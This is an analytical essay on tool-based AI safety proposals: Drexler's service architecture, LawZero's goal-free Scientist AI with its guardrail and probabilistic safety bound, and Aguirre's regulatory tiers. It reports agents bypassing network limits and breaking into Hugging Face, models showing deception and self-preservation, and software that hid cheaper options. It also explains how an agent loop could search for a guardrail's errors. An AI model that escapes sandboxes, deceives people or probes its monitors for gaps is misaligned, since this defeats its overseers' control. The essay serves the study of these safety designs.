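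The staff read the results and pick 20 molecules. A service that controls the laboratory's robots makes them, and it can order the chemicals it needs for them but nothing else. A monitoring service compares the measurements with the predictions. Suppose eight of the 20 damage kidney cells, which no service predicted. The staff then ask a development service for a better kidney predictor. It collects data on known toxins, trains a new model, tests it on substances that were not in the training data, and hands it over. If a molecule eventually looks good enough, the staff and the regulators decide whether to try it on patients.

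Drexler points out that nobody has to define human welfare for a machine here, because no machine is responsible for health as a whole. The staff do depend on predictions they can't verify by reasoning, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about proteins, but they can judge these predictions using rival proposals, criticism and laboratory tests.

If developers scored a design service by how often the staff pick its molecules, training would favour flattering descriptions, as with the travel software that hid a cheaper route. Drexler would instead score each molecule by the result expected if the laboratory makes it, so a persuasive description would not raise the score. He concedes that competition may still favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages".

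### General ability without a general agent

No service in the laboratory can do everything, but the collection can take on a new task by developing a new service for it, as it did for kidney damage. Drexler considers this ability to be general intelligence. On a slide in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) wrote that "comprehensive" in CAIS fills the role of "general" in AGI.

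The same person has both the ability to learn and the ability to do a job, but AI developers can separate the two. They train a model, freeze it and run the frozen copy. The kidney predictor therefore doesn't need to be able to train models, and it will be the same next month as when the staff tested it.

Drexler also uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue against the fear of instrumental convergence. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, it can go with a goal that has a fixed end date. A service with such a goal has little reason to stay switched on after that date, and if its job is small, gathering resources is mostly wasted effort.

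The AI researcher Richard Ngo pressed this point with Rohin Shah, who had published a summary of Drexler's report. Ngo asked what a service would do if it found a way to seize extra resources that would help with its bounded task. Shah agreed that it would seize them, but he hoped that a short enough deadline would prevent it from seizing and using a lot of resources.

The agent that bypassed OpenAI's network limits in September 2026 also had a bounded task, since it only had to complete a search. Giving a task an end point removes a system's reasons to act afterward, but it doesn't restrict how the system does the task.

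In addition to end points, Drexler wants objectives that penalize resource use and side effects, and he wants developers to restrict the information and resources each service receives. His case for safety therefore depends a good deal on someone enforcing limits from outside, as OpenAI tried to do with its sandbox.

### AI research without a machine that redesigns itself

Drexler thinks that the intelligence explosion Good predicted could happen without any machine redesigning itself. He assumes that advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks. Those tasks include the parts of AI research that people still do, so AI will speed those up too.

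AI research consists of jobs such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips, none of which requires a system that is good at everything. If one service finds a method that halves the cost of training, developers can use it to train a better chip-design service, and the new chips then speed up the search for training methods. AI technology as a whole can improve itself this way even though each service stays the same until its developers replace it.

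The premise about all human tasks is the weak point, since METR's tests in late 2026 suggested that some research tasks still needed people. But events have so far followed the order Drexler described. By METR's estimate, AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic while people remained in charge of the research.

Drexler also thinks that human oversight need not slow this process down. People could monitor basic research from outside and closely guide only the applications, where customers want guidance anyway. This is a good answer to Gwern's point that people are the slowest step, but it does less to address concerns about the pace itself. Better algorithms also make dangerous applications possible, and faster research leaves less time to prepare for them.

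### Work that doesn't divide neatly

Ngo (2019), who had talked with Drexler several times, argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He used writing his own post as an example of work that is hard to divide. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and it changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how several services would share the job of understanding an idea, or how a service that understood it would work with another that wrote essays.

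Ngo accepted that a general AI could have parts, but he doubted that it could stay competitive if people had to specify or even understand those parts. Without that requirement, he wrote, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the brain would be no less dangerous.

Shah made a similar argument from the history of machine learning. In computer vision and language processing, developers had got better results by training one network on a whole task than by connecting parts they had designed by hand. He expected collections of services to handle the most complex tasks at any given time, and single systems to take over those tasks as data and computing power grew.

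Drexler replied in emails to Shah that a broad set of abilities is not a single task. Organic chemistry, ancient Greek and traffic planning have few direct connections, so training on all of them together differs from training on one task from start to finish. Shah suspected that people see such neat divisions because their brains are limited.

### One general model in many roles

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early language model, a month after Drexler's report. By 2023 a single model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler reviewed his report in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, where he wrote that he had expected specialised systems to do these tasks. He had also argued that a unified AI would be more complex than a collection of services, and he admitted that language models had undercut that argument "significantly (but not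 decisively)".

Matthew Barnett thought the report had missed something crucial by neglecting foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses. He wrote in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* that the report gave him the impression developers would train a separate model from scratch for every task in the economy.

But companies often use a general model much as Drexler described, as several bounded services. They can call the same model as a planner, a programmer and a reviewer, and give each call its own instructions, data and end point. Most practitioners in the survey that Stein cites also limited how much their agents could do on their own.

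Using one model for everything weakens a safeguard in Drexler's original plan, which was to limit what a service could do by limiting what it learned. A model trained only on the language of menus can translate menus and do little else. A general model doing the same job may also be able to explain how to make nerve gas if given a different prompt. In his review, Drexler also called the news from language models "far from reassuring". He thought they have no goals of their own but can readily play the part of an AI with plans for world conquest if someone prompts them to.

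Drexler now expects general models to direct specialised ones. His argument in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) is partly about cost. The cost of training a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) multiplied by the amount of training text. Developers usually increase the text in proportion to the parameters, so the cost grows with the square of the model's size. For the price of training one model with 500 billion parameters, a company could train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with five billion each. The 10,000 small models would have 50 trillion parameters in total, 100 times as many as the large one.

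That comparison makes the small models look better than they are, because each would have to learn English separately and much of their combined capacity would be duplicated. Drexler lists other drawbacks. The cardiologists who could choose good training data for a heart model rarely know how to train one, and someone has to coordinate all the models afterwards. He expects AI assistants to take over much of both jobs.

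His best example is Biomni, a Stanford group's system in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. It resembles the tuberculosis laboratory, except that a general-purpose model coordinates the specialised tools.

His evidence about the wider industry is weaker. He says major companies already use such systems in production, but the figures are in an AI-written footnote that he didn't check, and he asks readers not to cite them. In the same month, *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) also argued for coordinating specialist models, but described ever-larger generalist models as "the prevailing approach". The following February, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) was still urging the field to change direction. Drexler seems to have predicted how people would use AI more accurately than how companies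 would train it.

### An agent that nobody designed

Services that are safe on their own could still be dangerous together. Drexler first replies that a group of rational agents need not behave like one rational agent. Suppose three services rank molecules A, B and C, and the laboratory follows the majority. One service prefers A to B and B to C, another prefers B to C and C to A, and the third prefers C to A and A to B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each service's preferences are consistent, but the group's are circular, like those of the agent that lost money on tickets to Chicago, New York and Memphis.

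A system of services doesn't have to maximise any utility function. That is only mildly reassuring, because a company may not have consistent preferences either and can still pursue profit for decades. Drexler himself expects organisations that use AI services to seek resources and power.

In an exchange with Shah, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how much protection dividing AI into services would give. Shah had imagined one service that spends an hour writing a plan and another that reads the plan and carries out the next step. Both finish quickly, but a scaffold can call them repeatedly until it reaches a distant goal. Dai asked why a plan to cure cancer could not include deceiving anyone who might interfere. He added that people could read such a plan and reject it, but someone in a hurry might train the planner to write for machines instead of people. Shah conceded the point, but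 said the dangerous subgoals would be in the plan and not in the service that wrote it. He felt that this would be easier to deal with, but couldn't really say why.

Ngo worried most about the service that coordinates the others. To manage complex projects, it would need to understand the world broadly and perhaps work on very long tasks. If it developed goals, it could use every other service to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would probably divide the coordinator into bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether services divided this way can compete. In 2025 Drexler acknowledged a version of this risk, writing that a model specialised in coordination might direct enormous AI resources while having minimal capabilities of its own. A regulator who tested each model separately for human-level ability could pass all of them and miss what they do together.

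Drexler's main protection against services that secretly cooperate is to give them opposing jobs. Some propose plans and others look for flaws. The critics keep no memory of earlier rounds, which makes it harder for them to build up an understanding with the proposers. The number of systems matters less than how they differ. A group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so having many agents is not enough. If a critic misses one dangerous plan in ten, three critics with unrelated blind spots will all miss the same plan one time in 1,000, while three copies of one critic may all miss it one time in ten. Companies that use one general model in every role are closer to having three copies unless they train each copy differently, and a new prompt may not remove a blind spot.

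People could also create the agent gradually, without intending to. Ngo described a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on how another AI carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, and the combined system may end up with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

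But Drexler doubts that competition will force companies to go that far. He expects them to hand over tactical decisions, where seconds count. In strategy, he thinks quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Senior people will probably also want to keep their authority. Shah agreed, and compared the arrangement to following Google Maps while checking that it isn't sending him down a closed road. Ngo thought this was weak control, with the AI as chief executive and the person as a board of directors ready to stop it.

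### If someone builds the agent anyway

In 2019 Drexler argued that an open-ended, self-modifying agent would offer "no compelling value". He held that services could do anything such an agent could do for its owner, and would be easier to build. If he is right, the stopping condition becomes much easier to meet, because a company would give up little by not building the agent.

Ngo expected someone to build a unified agent eventually. He thought it would overtake the services because it would have a more efficient structure and work harder at improving itself, and he didn't trust countries to coordinate well enough to prevent it. His argument doesn't require such agents to be likely. If they are ten times as dangerous as services, they are the larger threat once the chance that someone builds them exceeds one in ten.

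Drexler also argued that people could use superhuman services to prepare strong defences before anyone built a dangerous agent. Dai asked why there would be time to prepare, since someone could connect the services into an agent as soon as they were good enough. A person who hoped to take over the world would have a strong reason to build one before the defences were ready.

Language models have strengthened Dai's objection. In his 2023 review, Drexler says general agents may be easier to reach than he had thought, and that people will probably develop them even though services make them less valuable. He still knows of no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents are more useful or safer. He lists inertia and bragging rights among the reasons people build them anyway. He expects most of the danger to come from people who misuse AI.

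Drexler's recent essays also challenge the idea of stopping at a chosen level of AI. If many small models can together do the work of a large one, limiting the computing power used to train any single model becomes much less effective, and risky abilities could emerge outside large, visible companies. Drexler concludes that restricting development is becoming a less promising way to make AI safe, and he would put more effort into using AI for defence.

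## Bengio's Scientist AI, a predictor built without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the world's most-cited AI researcher, proposes building an AI system without goals, which he calls Scientist AI. Drexler wanted to limit what each AI system works on, whereas Bengio wants one system that understands the world as broadly as possible. It would estimate how likely statements are to be true, and people or other software would decide what to do with the estimates.

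Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed using Scientist AI as a tool for scientists, as a guardrail that checks AI agents' actions before they take them, and as a safer aid to building superintelligence. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop the idea. LawZero (2025) said it was founded in response to evidence that leading models were developing dangerous behaviour such as deception and self-preservation.

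In a talk that November, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argued that an AI can do serious harm on purpose only if it has both the capability and the intention. He expects capability to keep growing, so he works on the intention. He takes the laws of physics as his model because they predict where things will go without favouring any outcome.

Scientist AI therefore doesn't require limiting the machine's intelligence, unlike the proposal to keep AI subhuman. If it worked, the machine could remain a tool at any level of ability, and Vinge would be wrong that a machine far more intelligent than people can't be a tool.

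### Three pillars of agency

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's overview of the design, describes agency as resting on three pillars, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A set of scales can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness means favouring one outcome over another, all else being equal, as a chess engine favours winning. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning.

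Bengio and his colleagues expect a system to be much less dangerous if it lacks any one of intelligence, affordances or goals. A system without affordances can't affect the world even if it has goals, and one without goals has no reason to use its affordances toward any particular end. LawZero wants to keep the intelligence, restrict the affordances and remove the goals as far as possible.

Restricting affordances provides only limited safety, because the system still has to give answers and people act on them. Vinge's prisoner could influence the world outside the house in the same way. Bengio and colleagues count contact with human operators as an affordance even for a system confined to a sandbox. Most of the safety therefore has to come from the system's lack of goals.

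Goals could get into a predictor in two ways. A model trained on human writing learns how people use language to pursue their aims, and may imitate them. Rewarding a model for results during training can also give it aims that nobody specified. LawZero has a separate remedy for each.

### From "X" to "A said X"

Contextualization remedies imitation by changing the training data. Suppose the data include the sentence "Molecule 12 is safe for the kidneys" from a drug company's brochure. The contextualized version would be "The company stated in its 2024 brochure that molecule 12 is safe for the kidneys." This new sentence is true even if the company lied about the molecule.

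The training process then adds a hidden variable, "It is true that molecule 12 is safe for the kidneys", and the system has to estimate its probability. One possible explanation for why the company wrote the sentence is that the molecule is safe. Another is that the company wanted to sell the drug.

Suppose, for example, that 300 of 1,000 similar molecules are safe for the kidneys, and companies claim safety for 95 per cent of the safe ones and 80 per cent of the unsafe ones. That makes 285 true claims and 560 false ones, so a company's claim in its brochure raises the probability that a molecule is safe only from 30 to 34 per cent. Suppose also that independent laboratories report 90 per cent of safe molecules and 10 per cent of unsafe ones as safe. If one of them also reports that the molecule is safe, the probability rises to 82 per cent.

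Copying the brochure onto a thousand websites should add almost no evidence for its claims, because the company's wish to sell explains all the copies. Fornasiere and colleagues make the same point about an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. The system would learn more about the people who make such claims but would not necessarily agree with them.

Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements enter the data as facts. Everything else, including the claims in scientific papers, enters as something that somebody said. Users can then ask the predictor to imitate a person ("What would a doctor say about molecule 12?") or ask it about the world ("Is molecule 12 safe for the kidneys?").

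The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement given some starting assumptions and all the evidence. For a statement y in a context x, it is P₀(y | x, Dₙ), where P₀ stands for the starting assumptions and Dₙ for a fixed set of n training records. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the formal safety argument that Bengio's team published in mid-2026, calls a predictor honest, even if it is sometimes wrong, when its answers depend only on such inputs and not on their own consequences.

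A second component, the generator, proposes hypotheses and chains of argument, and the predictor estimates whether each step is true. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments. They compare the predictor to a court that judges the executive branch's case against someone.

LawZero has set out requirements for contextualization but has not yet published a finished algorithm. The method also relies on the hidden variables meaning what people would take them to mean. The team expects this because ordinary meanings give the simplest explanation of the data. For example, one fact about a molecule can explain the contents of brochures, laboratory reports and translations.

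When asked at the talk which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio named this one. He didn't expect the meanings to drift but couldn't completely rule it out. If "safe" came to mean "likely to win a regulator's approval", for example, the system would pass most tests and fail when regulators were mistaken.

### Training that ignores effects

The remedy for goals that come from rewards is consequence-invariant training, in which nothing rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.

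This matters even for a system that only makes forecasts. Imagine one that estimates how likely a bank is to fail this year. If it publishes 5 per cent, customers stay calm and the chance of failure is 5 per cent. If it publishes 99 per cent, customers withdraw their money and the chance becomes 99 per cent. Either forecast is accurate once it is public, but training that scored forecasts against outcomes would favour 99 per cent, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict. The system would learn to cause bank failures even though its developers asked only for accuracy.

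LawZero would train the predictor on a fixed set of records, so what happens after a forecast couldn't affect the current round of training. Developers also could not choose between saved versions based on how well each performed after release. They could add later events to the data for a new round, but only as ordinary records.

The predictor still has to account for the effects of forecasts, so it learns to answer hypothetical questions such as "If the published figure were 5 per cent, how likely would the bank be to fail?" The scaffold then chooses between the two accurate forecasts by a written rule, such as taking the one with less predicted harm. Choosing 5 per cent does steer events, but the aim is in the scaffold's code, where an auditor can read it. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting the system to answer these hypothetical questions accurately is still an open problem.

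*Safety from Honesty* also gives a mathematical test for hidden preferences. It swaps futures that were equally likely given the past, and a predictor with no preference between them must give matching answers. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and published forecasts can shift the odds. A predictor that treats up and down alike can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it equally towards −5. It could still steer the number towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged, and the paper acknowledges this gap.

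The requirement applies to the training process. Partly trained predictors will almost certainly break the symmetry through ordinary errors. The authors say outsiders would find it hard to certify the property by watching a system's behavior.

### Withholding an answer

Before the scaffold releases an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the risk of a specified harm, measured as the increase in log-odds. The log-odds of an event with probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, p / (1 − p).

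Suppose the probability of a laboratory accident is 1 in 1,000 if the system withholds an answer and 1 in 100 if it gives it. Giving the answer makes the odds about ten times as high, so the log-odds rise by 2.3. If the threshold is a rise of 1, the system withholds the answer. But it would release an answer that raised a risk from 50 to 70 per cent, because the log-odds would rise by only 0.85. Designers therefore have to choose the threshold with a particular harm in mind.

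Small increases can also accumulate. A hundred answers that each add 0.1 to the log-odds of the accident would all pass the guardrail, but if their effects add up, they multiply the odds by about 22,000. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* therefore has to assume separately that the guardrail keeps total risk acceptable over the system's whole period of use. It also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may be false if a doctor needs the answer for a patient.

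### The safety bound

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor that consistently underestimates harm could let dangerous answers through. The paper calls a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind its guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a limit set in advance. Its main theorem covers every stage of training:

Probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

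The definitions of R_shell and C_bad group all possible predictors into bands with similar training error. Before training, when the predictor's internal settings are random, some fraction of each band is dangerous. R_shell is the largest such fraction in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply a band's dangerous fraction.

The proof is short. After training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most C_bad times what it was before, and therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

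Nobody can compute either number directly in practice, so the theorem is only as reassuring as the reasons for thinking both are small. The authors expect R_shell to be small because the harms they have in mind would require many errors that fit together. They expect C_bad to be small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects, so any drift towards the dangerous ones would have to come from accidental correlations.

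Bengio uses the game of Go to illustrate how rare a dangerous predictor would be. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs 100 such moves, random play finds a winning sequence with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. The paper has a similar example about a chatbot for mental health. To make 100 healthy users severely ill, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper calls the figure illustrative and notes that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

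### When errors share a cause

The risk depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. Suppose, for example, that a harm requires six wrong safety judgements, and one predictor in 100 makes any given one of them. If the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all six is 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion. If this holds in every band, R_shell is also one in a trillion. Then, even if training multiplies the dangerous fraction by 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

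Now suppose that one predictor in 1,000 has a blind spot for slow, indirect harm, and that this blind spot causes all six errors at once. The other predictors make errors slightly less often, so each error still occurs in one predictor in 100. Testing the six judgements separately would show the same error rates as before, but R_shell is now about one in 1,000, a billion times higher. If C_bad is 10, the bound is 1 per cent. If C_bad is 1,000, the bound is 100 per cent, which provides no guarantee.

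The authors discuss such cases and accept that a systematic misreading of language would be dangerous if it happened to favour the specified harm. They expect this to be rare and to conflict with other things the system has learned. But dangerous predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors hardly affect the training score, so the authors require training to give noticeable weight to questions about safety.

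C_bad raises a different problem, because training can reach systems that are very rare among random programs. Programs that play Go well are about as rare as Bengio calculates, yet developers have built them. In the first stage of AlphaGo's training, a network learned only to predict human moves. It played like a strong amateur, although nothing had rewarded it for winning, because its data came from people who were trying to win. So training can reach rare systems without rewarding results, if the data lead there. Contextualization is meant to prevent this by making the system explain what people did instead of imitating it. The bound therefore depends on contextualization, which does not appear in the formula.

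To check whether R_shell is small, the paper proposes training many predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar training errors. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it, because the search might have missed them.

### What LawZero has and hasn't tested

The evidence for Scientist AI is theoretical so far. *Safety from Honesty* contains no experiments, and in 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that LawZero was still evaluating each component at increasing scales.

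LawZero's *Research* page summarises an experiment LawZero ran on existing language models. The researchers switched off parts of a model's internal activity, or added random noise to it, at one sentence, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers discuss whether such signals might allow a model to detect that it is being trained. That could matter for safety tests, but the experiment doesn't test contextualization or either term of the bound.

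Researchers could soon test the design itself in several ways. They could ask the same question in the "A said X" form and the "X is true" form, or in translation, and look for inconsistent answers. Bengio and his coauthors plan to train Scientist AI from a random start rather than from an existing language model, but they suggest that retraining such a model with their method could provide early evidence.

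LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety argument, claimed that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This is plausible for the predictor, since the errors that would let harmful answers through also make it less accurate. But there can still be a trade-off between safety and usefulness, because a guardrail that withholds more answers makes the system safer and less helpful.

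The announcement also says that the argument isn't an absolute guarantee and addresses only one risk, that a predictor will develop hidden goals. The argument doesn't cover people misusing an honest predictor, or the predictor's honest mistakes. If a harmful new chemical resembles a hundred harmless ones, the evidence may support a low estimate of harm, and an honest guardrail will let it through.

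The team doesn't claim to have solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report everything it has learned. Bengio argues that, with enough data and computing power, people could trust the system's confident answers of "true" or "false", though it might answer "unknown" even when it had in effect worked out the answer. He thinks this is enough for a guardrail, which can block an action when the answer is "unknown". But real systems have limited data and computing power, and the team accepts that some confident answers will be wrong. The team also can't rule out a hidden process inside the predictor that gives plausible explanations while lowering its estimates of harm, and relies on the bound to make this unlikely.

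### Competing with agents

Gwern's argument that systems learn better when they choose their own data applies to Scientist AI, which learns from a fixed set of records. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, it averages over them, and according to Fornasiere and colleagues, it has no drive to run an experiment to find out which is right.

Some critics doubt that such a system could discover causes. For example, people who take a certain vitamin may be healthier because of the vitamin, or because healthy people are more likely to buy it. Observing them can't show which explanation is right without further assumptions, but giving the vitamin to a random half of them can. However, the system's data would include the results of many experiments that people have run, and it could use general assumptions, such as that causes come before their effects. This helps more with questions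 that someone has studied than with new ones.

Bengio and colleagues think predictions can also be used to design experiments. Suppose theories A and B are equally likely. One test would come out positive half the time under either theory, so its result wouldn't help decide between them. Another would come out positive 90 per cent of the time under A and 10 per cent under B, so a positive result would raise the probability of A from 50 to 90 per cent. The predictor only has to supply these percentages, and a scaffold or a scientist can pick the second test. If people have to run each test, their speed still limits the research.

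*Safety from Honesty* responds to the worry about competition by letting the scaffold run searches and take other actions, as long as nobody trains the predictor on the effects of its own answers. But LawZero rules out training the predictor by reinforcement learning on completed tasks, which is one of the main methods companies have used to make their agents effective. The rule against choosing by consequences would also forbid the routine practice of comparing versions of a product by how customers respond to them.

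Another drawback is that the predictor has to be trained from a random start. The authors argue that with the same text and computing power as an ordinary language model, it would keep all the information needed to predict text. They describe this as an engineering requirement they haven't verified.

Scientist AI would have less trouble competing as a guardrail, because companies could add it to the agents they already sell. Its main drawback would be false alarms. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, one of them harmful, and the guardrail wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the harmless ones, the company's staff would have to review about 50 harmless actions for every harmful one. The guardrail also has to understand what the agent is doing. If the agent is much more capable, the guardrail must either block whatever it can't assess or let some of it through.

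### From predicting to choosing actions

Bengio's team acknowledges that people could turn Scientist AI into an agent. They could ask it how to reach a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. This is Tallinn's loop from 2011, and it works with purely factual questions too.

Suppose a company wants a new drug on sale by 2030. Its software uses the predictor to estimate the probability of this after each of several actions. The estimates are 40 per cent for running another trial and 55 per cent for bribing an official, so the software chooses the bribe. The predictor has no goal and does not distort its estimates, but the complete system pursues the company's goal. If keeping the staff from cancelling the project would raise the probability to 60 per cent, the software will choose that instead. Instrumental convergence can therefore appear in the complete system.

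*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something counts as an agent, even a thermostat, depends on where one draws its boundary and what one takes its goal to be. Likewise, the drug company's predictor is a tool on its own but forms an agent together with the loop.

At his talk, someone asked Bengio whether a system that predicts agents well is already capable of agency. He agreed that a scaffold could make it act as an agent, but said that humans would control this, and that the danger he wants to remove is agency nobody chose. Users can avoid the problem by asking only factual questions and not asking what an agent would do.

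Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version could enforce both rules, with a second copy of the system filtering out harmful questions, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD. But they also want the system to predict whether a policy would reduce carbon emissions, which depends on how people and companies respond. A ban on all questions about how agents behave would exclude much of economics and medicine, and a narrower ban would still allow the drug company's loop.

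That leaves the guardrail, which would block the bribe if its definition of harm includes bribery. *Safety from Honesty* says that a definition able to withstand a determined search for loopholes would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human interests. It adds that its own definition needn't be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the paper's analysis. This is reasonable for a predictor that answers questions, but a loop that looks for the most effective plan the guardrail will allow is itself a determined search for loopholes.

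The search also makes coordinated errors more likely. The bound is reassuring because a predictor's errors are unlikely to be coordinated by chance, but an agent can look for the errors it needs. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000 and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 harmful plans has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. OpenAI's agents have already looked for ways around security limits. Bengio says developers will have to design agents so that they don't exploit weaknesses in the guardrail, and the safety argument for the predictor doesn't cover agents built around it.

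Bengio and colleagues write that only global coordination, not a better design, can end the race to build agents. They hope countries will find it easier to agree on rules if they can get many of the benefits of AI from a system without goals.

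## Aguirre's proposal to limit AI to tools by law

Anthony Aguirre has drafted rules for the global coordination that Bengio and his colleagues call for. He is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes that governments stop companies from building AGI and superintelligence and steer them towards what he calls Tool AI.

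Aguirre uses "Tool AI" more broadly than Karnofsky did, to include agents that are limited enough for people to control reliably. A self-driving car can qualify even though it brakes without human approval. His rules would therefore keep the most dangerous agents off the market without confining all AI to giving advice.

### Three properties and four systems

Aguirre reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence". He thinks the worst risks come from systems that are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence at once. In March 2025, he said that only humans had this combination. Under his proposal, companies could still build systems that are strong in one or two of the three.

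A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some its developers never trained it for, and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

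Aguirre uses these properties to sort systems into five risk tiers, from RT-0 to RT-4. Four examples show how the sorting works.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | weak | weak | strong | RT-1 |
| GPT-4 as a chatbot | weak | strong | weak | RT-1 |
| A self-driving car as good as an expert driver | strong | weak | strong | RT-2 |
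| A coding agent from late 2026 | strong | strong | arguable | RT-2 or RT-3 |

AlphaFold outperforms people at its one task, and biologists decide what to do with its predictions. The self-driving car is in a higher tier because it acts by itself. It could kill someone, but it can't do unrelated tasks such as writing malware.

Coding agents are hard to classify under this proposal. An agent such as Claude Code is clearly autonomous, and the model inside it can also write essays or answer medical questions. Whether it matches experts across a broad range of tasks depends on which tasks a regulator picks. In METR's tests, for instance, models were much better at programming than at research judgement. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers for the drinks people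 wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost and lost money.

The agent probably belongs in RT-3, judging by Aguirre's examples, though a developer's lawyer could use such failures to argue for RT-2. Aguirre already counted OpenAI's o3 as strong in intelligence in early 2025, and coding agents have become much more capable since.

### What developers would have to prove

An RT-0 system would face no special rules. A company could train an RT-1 system freely, but might need approval to release it for some uses. The company would have to register an RT-2 system with a national authority, let independent auditors test it, and submit a safety case, which is a documented argument that the risk of major harm is below a set level.

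A developer would need the authority to approve a safety plan before training an RT-3 system. Before releasing the system, the developer would have to guarantee that it is controllable, resists misuse and has an off switch that nobody can remove. RT-4 covers any model above Aguirre's limits on computation, and he would ban those until countries agreed to raise the limits.

Aguirre calls his measures a prohibition on full AGI, but his rules would allow a developer to get one approved in RT-3 by giving guarantees that nobody can currently give. He wants a numerical probability of failure and a justification for it, as in other safety-critical fields. He hopes software will eventually prove that an AI has properties such as a working off switch, but people can currently prove only simple properties of short programs.

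New agencies take years to set up, so Aguirre would start with liability. Suppose a software firm builds a bookkeeping agent on another company's model, and the agent sends £4 million of a customer's money to a fraudster. Under ordinary fault-based law, the customer has to show that somebody was careless, which is difficult when nobody understands why the model sent the money. Aguirre would make both companies strictly liable if the agent was strong in all three properties. The customer would then only have to show that the agent caused the loss, and could recover the full £4 million from either company. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, and the worst cases could be crimes.

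A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or provably safe, or that it used no more than a tenth of the computation the caps allow. For example, a firm could have its software prepare payments for an employee to approve. The liability rule would change the calculation behind Gwern's argument that people are the slowest step. If the approvals cost £200,000 a year and strict liability would add £300,000 a year in expected damages, the firm saves money by keeping the employee.

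Liability works less well against the disasters Aguirre fears most, because a company can't pay for a harm larger than everything it owns. He agrees that liability is the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks and wants the tiers to take over once regulators are ready.

### Counting and capping computation

Aguirre's other proposals limit computation, which he measures in FLOP (single additions or multiplications). Developers would have to report any model that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training or runs at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The initial caps would be 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running. He estimated that GPT-4 had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training and said that no model had yet reached 10²⁷.

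The cap on running is meant to stop an AI from thinking much faster than people can follow, but its effect depends on the model. By Aguirre's rough estimates, a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to process text at human speed, so the cap would let it run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a person. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, needed about 10²⁰ FLOP per second to match human speed on a set of abstract puzzles, so the same cap would hold it to about that speed.

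Companies would look for ways around the training cap. An obvious one is to train a model on a larger model's answers, so Aguirre would count the larger model's training towards the smaller one's total. Suppose a company trains a large model with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and uses its answers to train a smaller model with another 2 × 10²⁶. Each training run is below the cap, but the smaller model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is above it.

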